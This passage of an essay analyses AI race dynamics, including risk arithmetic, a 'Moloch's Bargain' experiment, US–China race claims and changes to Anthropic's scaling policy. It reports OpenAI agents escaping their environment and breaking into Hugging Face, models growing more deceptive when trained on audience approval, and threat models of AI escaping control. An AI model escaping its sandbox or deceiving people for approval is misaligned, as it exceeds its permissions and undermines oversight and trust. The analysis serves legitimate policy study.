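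A limit that sounds strict for one company can allow a great deal of total risk, because risks add up over time as well as across companies. Gan (2026) calculates in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a 1% monthly chance of catastrophe comes to about 11% over a year. The AI Futures Project has suggested a cap of 1% a month for each company as an example of a possible rule. If five companies spent a year exactly at that cap, and their risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 45%.

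Even the additive formula may underestimate the risk of losing control over AI systems. Williams and colleagues point out that a second model with a 1% chance of escaping control could double the risk, and that escaped models might also exchange code or strategies and become harder to stop.

### A safety method that everyone can copy

One developer can reduce the total risk far more if it discovers something its rivals can use. Suppose one of our five developers, each with a 5% risk of an accident, finds a method that halves the risk wherever it is used. If only the inventor adopts it, the total risk falls from 22.6% to 20.6%. If all five adopt it, the total falls to 11.9%. Keeping the method private and cutting the inventor's own risk to 1% would leave the total at 19.4%, so sharing it would do much more good.

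Safety research is a best-shot case, because the result depends on the best method anyone finds. Hirshleifer expected underinvestment to be worst in such cases. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) explains that safety work has the same problem as the filters on Alexander's lake, because most of the benefit goes to others. In Varian's model, the participant with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work. A developer that cares unusually much about safety could make a big difference, even if none of its rivals share its values.

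Rivals will readily copy a safety method that also improves their products, but may ignore one that makes those products slower or more expensive. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety research also advances capabilities, so publishing it may help rivals build more powerful systems. Rivals might also use a safety improvement as a reason to take more risk elsewhere. The Effective Altruism Forum post *assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that work similar to what AI companies already do usually has little effect on the overall balance, while more ambitious safety approaches and policy advocacy can change it.

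It is also unclear how much of this research requires a frontier developer. A university could discover a method that everyone copies, without adding another competitor to the race. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety measures may need advanced AI, which is the best argument for doing the work inside a frontier company.

### If only the winner matters

The calculation is different if the first company to build a sufficiently powerful AI settles the outcome for everyone, as in Armstrong's race model. The total risk is then the sum of each developer's risk multiplied by its chance of winning. Suppose a careful developer has a 30% chance of winning and a 5% risk of disaster if it wins, while its rival has a 70% chance of winning and a 20% risk. The total risk is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20%, or 15.5%.

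If 10 points of winning probability move to the careful developer, so that it has a 40% chance and its rival 60%, the total risk falls by 1.5 percentage points to 14%. That reduction is the 10 points moved multiplied by the 15-point difference in risk between the two developers. Anyone who wants to help the careful developer win should compare this reduction with what the developer gives up to win. If it gains the 10 points by cutting safety tests, and its own risk rises from 5% to 8.75% as a result, the whole benefit disappears.

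*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how developers respond to outside help. Each developer divides its computing power between performance and safety, and an outsider can make computing power cheaper for one of them. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer believes safety is much harder to achieve than its competitor does, helping the more worried developer is better for safety than helping the other. But if it is only somewhat more worried, helping it often makes things worse. If either developer can cause a disaster, even a big difference in how worried they are doesn't guarantee that helping the more worried one is better.

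Another version of the model defines the careful developer as the one that thinks a disaster would be worse. In many of the settings tested, it was better to help the less careful developer, because the careful one wouldn't compromise as much on safety to compete. Only very large subsidies had a simple effect. Either developer became almost perfectly safe when it had so much help that nobody could compete with it. These results come from computer calculations at selected settings, not general proofs, and the firms in the model value safety only because a disaster would harm them. But the results are a good reason not to assume that giving money to the more careful developer always improves safety.

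### When a careful developer joins the race

So far we have assumed that the careful developer is in the race from the start. Someone deciding whether to found or fund a careful company has to compare the race with that company to a race with one fewer developer.

If four developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 18.5%. Adding a careful fifth developer with a 1% chance raises it to 19.4%. Even a careful developer adds some risk, so joining is justified only if it makes the others safer.

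It doesn't have to make them much safer. If each rival's risk after entry is r, the total is back where it started when

(1 − r)⁴ × 0.99 = 0.95⁴,

which gives r ≈ 4.76%. If the newcomer's example, research or support for regulation lowers each rival's risk by slightly more than this quarter of a percentage point, its entry reduces the total. If it influences only one rival, that rival's risk has to fall from 5% to about 4%. As a rule of thumb, when the risks are small, the rivals' risks must fall by about as much in total as the newcomer's own risk. So a founder who overestimates their own company's safety also underestimates how much influence it needs. If its risk is really 3%, each rival's has to fall to about 4.27%.

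A similarly small increase in rivals' risk would cancel the benefit. Suppose the newcomer lowers each rival's risk to 4.7%. The total is then 18.3%, slightly lower than before it joined. But adding another strong competitor may also speed up the race and leave everyone less time for safety work. If that adds 0.1 percentage points to each rival's risk, the total is 18.7%, which is higher than it would have been without the newcomer.

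The time involved might be short. In Gan's scenario, a lab that devoted all its computing power to safety research would need 2.9 months to halve the danger from its models. At that rate, losing about six days of work would make the danger 5% greater, which is roughly the relative improvement the newcomer needed. Labs that devote less computing power to safety lose less safety research with each day, so the real figure would be more than six days. But nobody can measure either effect precisely enough for this calculation to show whether founding a careful company was right.

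If only the winner matters, the case for joining is much stronger. Four equally matched developers, each with a 5% risk, give a total risk of 5%, since one of them will win. If a newcomer with a 1% risk has a one-in-five chance of winning, the total falls to 4.2%, even if the newcomer doesn't influence the others. The others' risks would have to rise from 5% to 6% each to cancel the benefit. Two people who agree about how careful a company is can still disagree about whether it should exist if one expects a single decisive winner and the other fears an accident at any company.

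A developer may also defend its presence by pointing to its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what its rivals already create. When the risks are independent, this is its own risk multiplied by the chance that nobody else causes a disaster. For the newcomer at 1%, that is 1% × 81.5%, or about 0.8 percentage points. By this measure, the same developer looks less harmful when its rivals are more reckless. If its four rivals had a 50% risk each, the newcomer would add only about 0.06 points.

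The blog post *marginal risk is bs* argues against this reasoning with the example of a careless virus laboratory that has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. The laboratory's conduct would not become acceptable if it learned that another laboratory was equally careless. One reader replied with an extreme case in which each developer is 80% likely to build a superintelligence, and the first one built has a 90% chance of killing everyone. With two developers, the chance that everyone dies is 86.4%, and with three it is 89.3%, so the third adds less than 3 points. The post's author accepted the correction but pointed out that each developer's share of the total is larger when the risks are small. The moral objection doesn't depend on these sums, because it may be unacceptable to impose even a small addition to a very large risk on other people.

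### Flaws that several companies share

Most of these sums treat failures at different companies as unrelated, but the companies train similar models on much of the same data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. Wrong forecasts are very different from disasters, but a hidden flaw in a popular training method could put every company that used it in danger at once.

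Suppose there is a 5% chance that all five developers share a fatal flaw, and no other danger. Each developer still has a 5% risk, but the total is 5% instead of the 22.6% for independent risks, because they all fail together or not at all. If one careful developer avoids the flaw, the total is still 5%, because the other four still share it. If about half of each developer's risk comes from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the total is 14.4%. Making one developer perfectly safe then lowers the total to 12.1%, a reduction of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 4.1 when the risks are independent.

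Flaws that all developers share reduce the benefit of one company's care. They also reduce the harm from a careful newcomer, since some of the disasters it might cause would have happened anyway. And they increase the value of a method that fixes them, if other developers can copy it.

Reducing one kind of risk can also increase another. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if people learned that AI was unlikely to take over by itself, catastrophic misuse might become more likely. That seems plausible, since an AI that reliably obeys its owner is more useful to an owner with terrible aims. A developer that makes AI easier to control may therefore reduce the total risk by less than it reduces the risk of accidents.

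### Using AI for defence

A careful developer could also use its AI to protect people from other companies' systems, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes a British government project that used frontier AI to search government code and found hundreds of potential vulnerabilities in its pilot. A repaired system is harder to attack with any model, so this work can reduce even weakest-link risks, which the developer's own restraint hardly affects.

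In the example with four rivals at 5% and a newcomer at 1%, defence would justify the newcomer's entry if it prevented more than about one in 21 of the disasters its rivals would otherwise cause. If it prevented one in five, the total risk would fall to 15.9%, from 18.5% without the newcomer, even if the rivals became no more careful.

It is much harder to know whether one company's AI could stop another's from escaping human control. The winner-only case assumes something close to this, since it requires the first powerful AI to prevent later ones from doing serious harm. A defender would probably need AI about as capable as the systems it was defending against, so it would have to stay near the front of the race, which would make the race faster and more dangerous. Shared flaws would also make its AI a worse guard, because it might have the same blind spots as the systems it was watching.

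## Are developers forced to race, or do they choose to?

Models of the AI race are built on the assumption that a developer with a rival close behind will be less careful. That seems likely, but it is hard to prove of any particular company. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangerous abilities, down from months in the past. People who knew the process blamed the pressure to release quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Both explanations could be true, and outsiders who find out how long a test took still can't tell what the testers would have found with more time.

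OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 is just as hard to interpret. Some of its AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, but Axios reported that it released GPT-6 Astra within weeks. The pause shows that competition left the company some choice, though it might have waited longer before the release if it had no competitors. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic over the race, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Coxon had a closer view than most people, but was describing where the two companies are heading and didn't identify a test that either of them skipped.

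### When language models compete for an audience

An experiment can isolate the effect of competitive pressure better than a news report can. In "Moloch's Bargain", El and Zou had two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of every text. Another model then played 20 readers, who commented on both versions and chose between them. El and Zou trained the writing model on the versions that most readers preferred. In a variant, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

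They then compared each trained model with its untrained self on 1,024 new items per task. A third model checked the messages for deception, which meant false product claims in the sales task and disinformation in the other two. These are the results for the variant with comments:

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
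| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. But it remained uncommon, and the study's best-known figures make the effect look larger than it was. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with 14% more deception, but these numbers come from different training methods, and the one that produced the 6.3% gain increased deception by only 5.7%. The "sales" are choices between two pitches, so a 6.3% gain means the trained model won 56.3% of its contests. The election figures combine results from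 different models, since the gain in votes is Llama's and the rise in disinformation is Qwen's.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined by age, income and education instead of by a life story. The trained models again won more often, and false product claims rose by 18% on average. But election disinformation stayed level on average, and posts that encouraged harmful behaviour became slightly rarer. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

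The experiment supports one part of the Moloch argument quite well. Keeping whatever an audience likes best can increase deception without anyone wanting it, much as Alexander's rats lost their art without deciding to. A company that trains its models on users' approval could get the same result without noticing.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about how companies behave. It included no rival firms, and the simulated readers couldn't check a claim, return a product or sue. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description hadn't mentioned the material. A real buyer would find out what the case was made of. A real company can also look at a result like this and change what it trains for. OpenAI already does this to some extent. Its system rejected the job when El and Zou tried to train one of its models on election material. They found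 no comparable restriction on training for sales or for attention on social media. So even in this experiment, people decided what the models would compete for and which methods to allow.

### When people race each other

The closest thing to direct evidence about human racers comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which analysed the choices of 338 people who played an online game in pairs. Each player ran a company developing a new technology. In every round, they could play safe and advance one step, or cut corners to advance one and a half steps and earn more money. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, compared with at most 2.4 for a single round. But a winner who had cut corners might suffer a setback and lose everything. For someone who had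 cut corners in every round, the chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who disliked gambling would be more careful than others. Neither prediction came true. They then looked for other patterns, and the strongest was that players copied their rivals. If a player was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds that they would cut corners in the next round were nearly twice as high when the rival had just cut corners.

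Being behind also mattered, but less clearly than the title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of cutting corners by about a quarter, though this result was barely statistically significant. Players who had just cut corners were no more careful when ahead.

The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so the patterns should be tested again before anyone relies on them. Every player also had a rival, so the study can't show how much more careful people would be without one. A setback also hurt only the player who had it, unlike an AI disaster.

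Even so, the payoffs help to show how much choice players had. In the group with a 90% maximum risk, two players who always played safe could expect about 59 units each over a race of average length, while two who always cut corners could expect only about 7. But a player whose rival was certain to always play safe could cut corners once, win the whole prize and expect about 99. If the rival responded by cutting corners once too, they would tie and could expect about 54 each. People in this group cut corners often. The payoffs gave them a reason to do it a little, but the rules didn't force a pair to keep doing it round after round.

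### A race that may not pay

In a 2023 essay for TIME, "AI is not an arms race", Katja Grace, who has led large surveys of AI researchers, argued that the arms race comparison is misleading. In a conventional arms race, a country that doesn't arm is at the mercy of one that does, so arming is in its interest even if everyone ends up worse off. But a developer that hurries and loses control of its AI suffers along with everyone else, so going slowly could be the better choice even for someone completely selfish.

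*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies this argument to the United States and China. A country that starts a race may lose it, especially if spies can steal its progress. It may also provoke a war, because a government that expects its rival to gain a permanent advantage has a reason to attack while it still can. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that either country would attack a nuclear power over software that looks harmless, but they think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. A country that wins without a war may still be unable to control its AI.

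The best reply is that this works only if the rival isn't already racing. If it is, your own restraint doesn't protect you from its accidents. A small calculation shows when the reply succeeds. Suppose two equally capable developers each have a chance p of causing a disaster if they race, and a disaster at either ruins both. A developer values its own success at 1 and its rival's safe success at v. If it drops out, it can expect (1 − p)v. If it stays in, both developers have to avoid disaster and it has an even chance of winning, so it can expect (1 − p)²(1 + v)/2. Dropping out is better when

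v > (1 − p)/(1 + p).

With a 5% risk at each developer, dropping out is better only if v is above 0.90, so a developer should stay in the race unless it thinks its rival's success would be almost as good as its own. The threshold falls to 0.67 with a 20% risk and 0.33 with a 50% risk. More rivals also make dropping out more attractive. With four rivals instead of one and a 20% risk at each developer, the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.44, because a racer adds the same danger for a smaller chance of winning.

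The calculation leaves out anything a company might do for safety from inside the race, such as discovering a method that its rivals copy. But it shows that whether racing is in a developer's interest depends heavily on what it thinks of its rivals. Two executives could agree about how dangerous AI is, yet only the one with the lower opinion of the rival might feel compelled to race. So claims about how terrible a rival's victory would be deserve as much scrutiny as claims about how dangerous the technology is.

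### Is China racing?

In American politics, the rival is nearly always China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes senators from both parties at a hearing in May 2025. Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, and Democrat Maria Cantwell also wanted to win. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked them for sensible regulation "that does not slow us down". In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause and said that "nothing else matters" if China pulled ahead on AI.

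Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. It rests on the assumptions that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments care above all about survival. If both are true, China has strong reason to stop America from building it first, by force if necessary. A system powerful enough to defeat any army would also be extremely dangerous if it escaped control. Whoever did control it could dominate their own country as well as foreign ones, so Katzke and Futerman count damage to liberal democracy among the risks.

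This is a strong answer to Bessent, but not to everyone who wants to race. The forum post *China won't win the AI race* points out that many officials and investors expect AI to bring gradual economic and military gains instead of one decisive victory, so they have a reason to keep up that doesn't imply a sudden war or a takeover. The post calls the case for racing sloppy but accepts that someone might reach that conclusion if countries fail to coordinate. It argues that anyone who does should regret it and keep looking for a way out.

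But if the gains are gradual, a developer also loses less by delaying. An article on Lawfare criticises the word "race" because AI competition has no finish line. It adds that rivals quickly copy what the leader discovers. If so, an American company that hurries also helps its Chinese competitors advance, because they would have less to copy if it slowed down.

There is also the factual question of whether China is trying to win. Few people outside the field were discussing an AI race when Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University published *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They acknowledged that companies were competing for scarce researchers and that China had announced ambitious goals, but warned that describing AI as a race could itself encourage people to neglect safety and make conflict more likely.

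Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage that appears in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important ways still is one. A race needs at least two competitors who want to win, and the strong version of the story comes almost entirely from the West. He and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI, wrote in The Wire China that most influential policy advisers in China don't expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, to arrive soon. The two also wrote that the race to build it is between American companies.

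Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives more evidence. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and focuses on getting AI into ordinary industries. The five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions only exploring ways to develop general AI. The government hasn't pooled the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt to build AGI would require. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that do want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

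American companies have benefited from the story of a race with China. According to Transformer, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's AI policy suggestions to the Trump administration mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every request, including looser copyright rules for training data.

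Anthropic has promoted the story too. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that China could overtake America if it built powerful AI first, and has called for tighter limits on selling China advanced chips. In Anthropic's defence, such limits could give American companies a longer lead and so more time to be careful, if they used the time that way. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also report that some American experts say the limits have made it harder to work with China on safety.

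A false belief that another country is racing can start a race. If American officials think China is racing, they relax their own rules and try to hold China back. Chinese officials notice, and those who argue for caution find it harder to win support. In an AI plan published in the summer of 2025, the Trump administration began by declaring a race for "global dominance". At a meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said the plan had made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. This is only one person's account, but it fits this pattern.

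None of this shows that China would pause if America did. Official plans may not reveal everything, and a government that isn't racing now could start once it saw what American systems could do. Rendall and colleagues write only that China doesn't *yet* appear bent on racing. Chinese developers are also close enough behind that they could take the lead without any special effort if the Americans stopped for long. So the evidence is a much better argument for slowing down somewhat than for stopping indefinitely. It also makes "China won't pause" a poor excuse for companies to rush when their nearest competitors are mostly American and subject to the same laws.

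### Money, selfishness and blame

Developers may be hurrying to make money as well as out of fear of a worse competitor. A reputation for building the most powerful technology in the world helps them raise funds. In June 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro warned that AI might soon be able to design its own successors, and they suggested a temporary slowdown. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher known for his scepticism about the industry, told people not to believe it. He called the proposal "cost-free" and, as Outlook Business reports, thought that Anthropic, ahead of an expected public share sale, was promoting an option it had no intention of taking. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, took the proposal more seriously because several leading companies had recently moved towards stricter reviews of their models.

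Marcus may be right about the motive, but a convenient statement can still be sincere. Telling investors that your product might escape human control could also discourage them from buying shares. Marcus has identified a difference between AI companies and the farmers on Alexander's lake. A farm that filters its waste gives up a known sum each month. A frontier developer's value depends mostly on what investors expect it to earn, so falling behind could cost far more than the safety work itself. But a company can lose a large part of that value without going out of business. If its leaders refuse to accept the loss, they are making a choice, even if many people in their position would do the same.

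Alexander's farmers also care only about themselves. The blogger who would rather assume 95% selfishness points out that real people often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, as some actual prisoners did when researchers had them play it. Races to the bottom are also rarer than the theory predicts. The blogger cites research that found none between countries over air pollution, though there was some evidence of one over labour rules.

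On the lake, 5% unselfishness wouldn't be enough. A filter costs $300 and brings the other farms $999 in total, so a farmer who valued a neighbour's dollar at five cents would consider the filter worth about $51. He would have to value that dollar at about 30 cents to pay for the filter. The blogger's own solution for the lake is a court-enforced contract, which isn't so different from Alexander's.

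The argument looks much better for AI, because the possible harm is so large. Suppose an AI disaster would kill all eight billion people, and a company could make it a tenth of a percentage point less likely by spending $10 billion. That would save eight million lives on average, at $1,250 each. An executive wouldn't need to be exceptionally altruistic to pay that.

But they would have to believe that the money would reduce the risk. If a rival would build the same dangerous system a month later, the delay may achieve little, and an unselfish executive might decide to stay in the race. So unselfishness helps most when developers also trust each other. The blogger seems to have seen that AI was a harder case, since he made an exception for superintelligence in an otherwise cheerful essay.

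Others object that the word "Moloch" excuses those who make the decisions by blaming a system in which nobody is responsible. The objection has some merit. Unlike Steve the fish farmer, who didn't invent fish farming, the founders of AI companies chose to start them, and some have helped spread the belief that a race is unavoidable. But a person can have strong incentives to do something harmful and still be responsible for doing it, and we may need to understand those incentives to stop the next person from doing the same.

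A fairer way to judge whether a company is trapped is to see how it responds to a rule that would also bind its competitors. A farmer who won't install a filter alone has a good claim to be trapped if he votes to make filters compulsory, but not if he pays to defeat the rule. In August 2025, according to Transformer, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that has since raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. A company can oppose a badly written law and still want a better one, so the test has to consider what the company supports as well as what it fights.

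### The case for competition

Some critics see no trap to escape because they think AI is much less dangerous than the companies claim. The best-known example is Yann LeCun's estimate that AI has less than a 0.01% chance of destroying humanity. If he is right, getting better medicine and cheaper services sooner could easily outweigh the risk, though a 0.01% chance of killing eight billion people still amounts to 800,000 expected deaths.

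Marcus has a more moderate view. *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* quotes a passage from summer 2025 in which he rejected forecasts that AGI was two or three years away, because language models still failed at simple tasks such as telling the time and counting letters. Progress since then has weakened that argument. By September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous open questions in mathematics. But Marcus never concluded that safety could wait, because he thought even 10 or 20 years would be a short time to prepare. So his disagreement with the people who fear a race is mostly about timing.

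LeCun's confidence is also unusual among experts. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or more. Such an AI wouldn't necessarily gain power or kill anyone, so the survey doesn't show that disaster is likely, but it makes it hard to be nearly certain that disaster is impossible.

Other defenders of competition accept that AI is dangerous but are more afraid of a monopoly. If only one company had the most capable AI, nobody else could easily check its claims, offer its customers an alternative or resist it if it abused its power. Rivals with similarly capable AI can do all three. Ending a race often removes some of this protection. In 2000 PayPal and Elon Musk's company X.com, whose staff had been working 100-hour weeks to beat each other, ended their contest by merging. A merger between two frontier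 developers would also end the race between them, but it would create a more powerful company with one fewer rival.

This is a serious objection to any plan that relies on one trusted developer winning, but it is a weaker defence of the present race. Competitors restrain each other only while none of them is far ahead, and each is trying to get far ahead. If the first company to build superintelligence could hold off all the others, the race would only decide which company got the monopoly. Companies also have the strongest reason to cut corners while they are level, at least in models like Armstrong's where a tiny lead decides the winner.

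Competition is possible without haste, though. If every farm on the lake had to run a filter, the thousand farms could still compete on the price and quality of their fish.

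## Can a careful developer bind itself or stop while its rivals continue?

A developer that doesn't want to wait for a law can promise on its own to stop if its safeguards fall behind its models, or it can simply stop when it sees a reason to. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023 and dropped it in February 2026, arguing that a company that paused alone could make the world less safe. Nine months later it delayed its next model anyway. OpenAI also paused part of its work twice in 2026.

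### The pledge of 2023 and its exceptions

Anthropic published the first *safety framework*, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards apply as its models become more capable. Anthropic based its policy on the rules that American laboratories follow for dangerous germs, and divided models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. An ASL-2 model might explain how to make a biological weapon, but unreliably and in no more detail than a web search. An ASL-3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use such a weapon. Each higher level required stronger safeguards. If Anthropic could build a more capable model before its safeguards were ready, it had to pause training or delay the release.

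The policy had some effect. In February 2025 safety staff warned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. The model was about to launch, rivals were rushing out their own, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, he told the team to take the time it needed. The tests took almost a week and showed the model was less dangerous than the staff had feared. Amodei called the delay painful, but it was much shorter than the long pause the policy seemed to require if the safeguards weren't ready.

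The pledge always had an exception for rivals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, describes how the exception widened. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would be adding little risk. It would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the US government to regulate them.

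Anthropic changed other parts of the policy as its models approached the thresholds. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that when Anthropic released its first model with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it had described the capabilities that would require ASL-4 but not the warning-sign tests it had also promised. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later revision had changed how the levels worked. That same month Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasonably argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. But a company is only weakly bound by rules it can revise just before they become burdensome.

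Anthropic's board can change the policy whenever it likes, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. This is an important difference from the race model in which a leader commits itself first, because that leader cannot lower its safety level later.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic blames a "collective action problem", which is much the same as a coordination failure. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all the developers do. If one paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. So it gave up the pledge because it expected this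 problem, not because it had tried a long pause and fallen behind.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Transformer in *The end of voluntary pauses* that the company had hoped its unilateral commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, but that this hadn't happened. He also said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also quotes.

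The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but protection against theft by hostile governments, which the old policy would have required for more dangerous models, became a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with its reasons for going ahead despite the risks, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it doesn't regard as hard commitments.

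### What Anthropic promises now

A short appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets out how the company will respond to its competitors. The last row below covers the situations that the other three leave out.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | It will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
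| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of that kind | It will at least match their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay |
| Anything else | No promised delay, though it "would strongly consider pausing" |

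The first two promises apply only to highly capable models. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model also counts if AI's contribution to research has probably doubled the pace of progress, compared with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much.

That may not be far off. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was much of the reason, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic itself judges whether it has crossed its threshold, and METR's estimate doesn't show that it has, because the threshold concerns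 capabilities as a whole and uses an earlier baseline.

The conditions are demanding even for a highly capable model. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The policy doesn't define "soon", but if a few months counts, Anthropic will hardly ever have the lead that triggers the first promise. A single reckless competitor cancels the second. The last row covers the remaining case, in which several developers are close together and at least one can't show that its system is safe. Anthropic has promised no delay in this situation, which is the one that people who fear the race worry about most.

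The second promise could still be useful if every developer made it. Once they were all careful, none could relax without breaking its word, much as neither player in an assurance game wants to leave the careful equilibrium. But the promise gives them no way to reach that point, because each can wait for the others to go first.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, accepts that these promises are weak and sees them mainly as a signal of Anthropic's intentions. Companies know little about each other's safeguards or about the models their rivals use only internally. He fears that a stricter rule could force Anthropic into a very expensive pause that nobody, including people worried about safety, thought was a good idea.

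### A broken promise or an honest correction?

Karnofsky believes the original pledge was a mistake. He works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he is not neutral, but most of his argument can be assessed without trusting him. The higher safety levels would have required Anthropic to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from thieves backed by governments. He saw no way to do this within about two years except by pausing, possibly for years. The research organisation RAND has said that no one can currently reach the highest level of security it defines.

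If declaring a model dangerous means shutting down the business, staff will also look hard for reasons to conclude that it isn't dangerous yet. Karnofsky would rather set goals that are ambitious but achievable. His best example is the old policy's ASL-3 rules, which required Anthropic to stop users from tricking its models into helping with weapons. That took the cooperation of many departments with other priorities, and he doubts it would have happened without the policy.

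Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options when it couldn't meet its own standards. It could pause and fall behind, though they doubted it would ever have done so. It could use the exception for rivals, which would have tempted it to play down the risk it was adding. Or it could openly drop the pledge and offer more transparency instead, which they think was the best option.

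But Williams and Freund think something valuable was lost when Anthropic changed its policy. If a leading company had stopped work because it considered its own model too dangerous, the public and governments would have paid attention. A Risk Report in which a company admits to an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead won't have the same effect. Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and they think Anthropic could have promised more. For example, it could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability.

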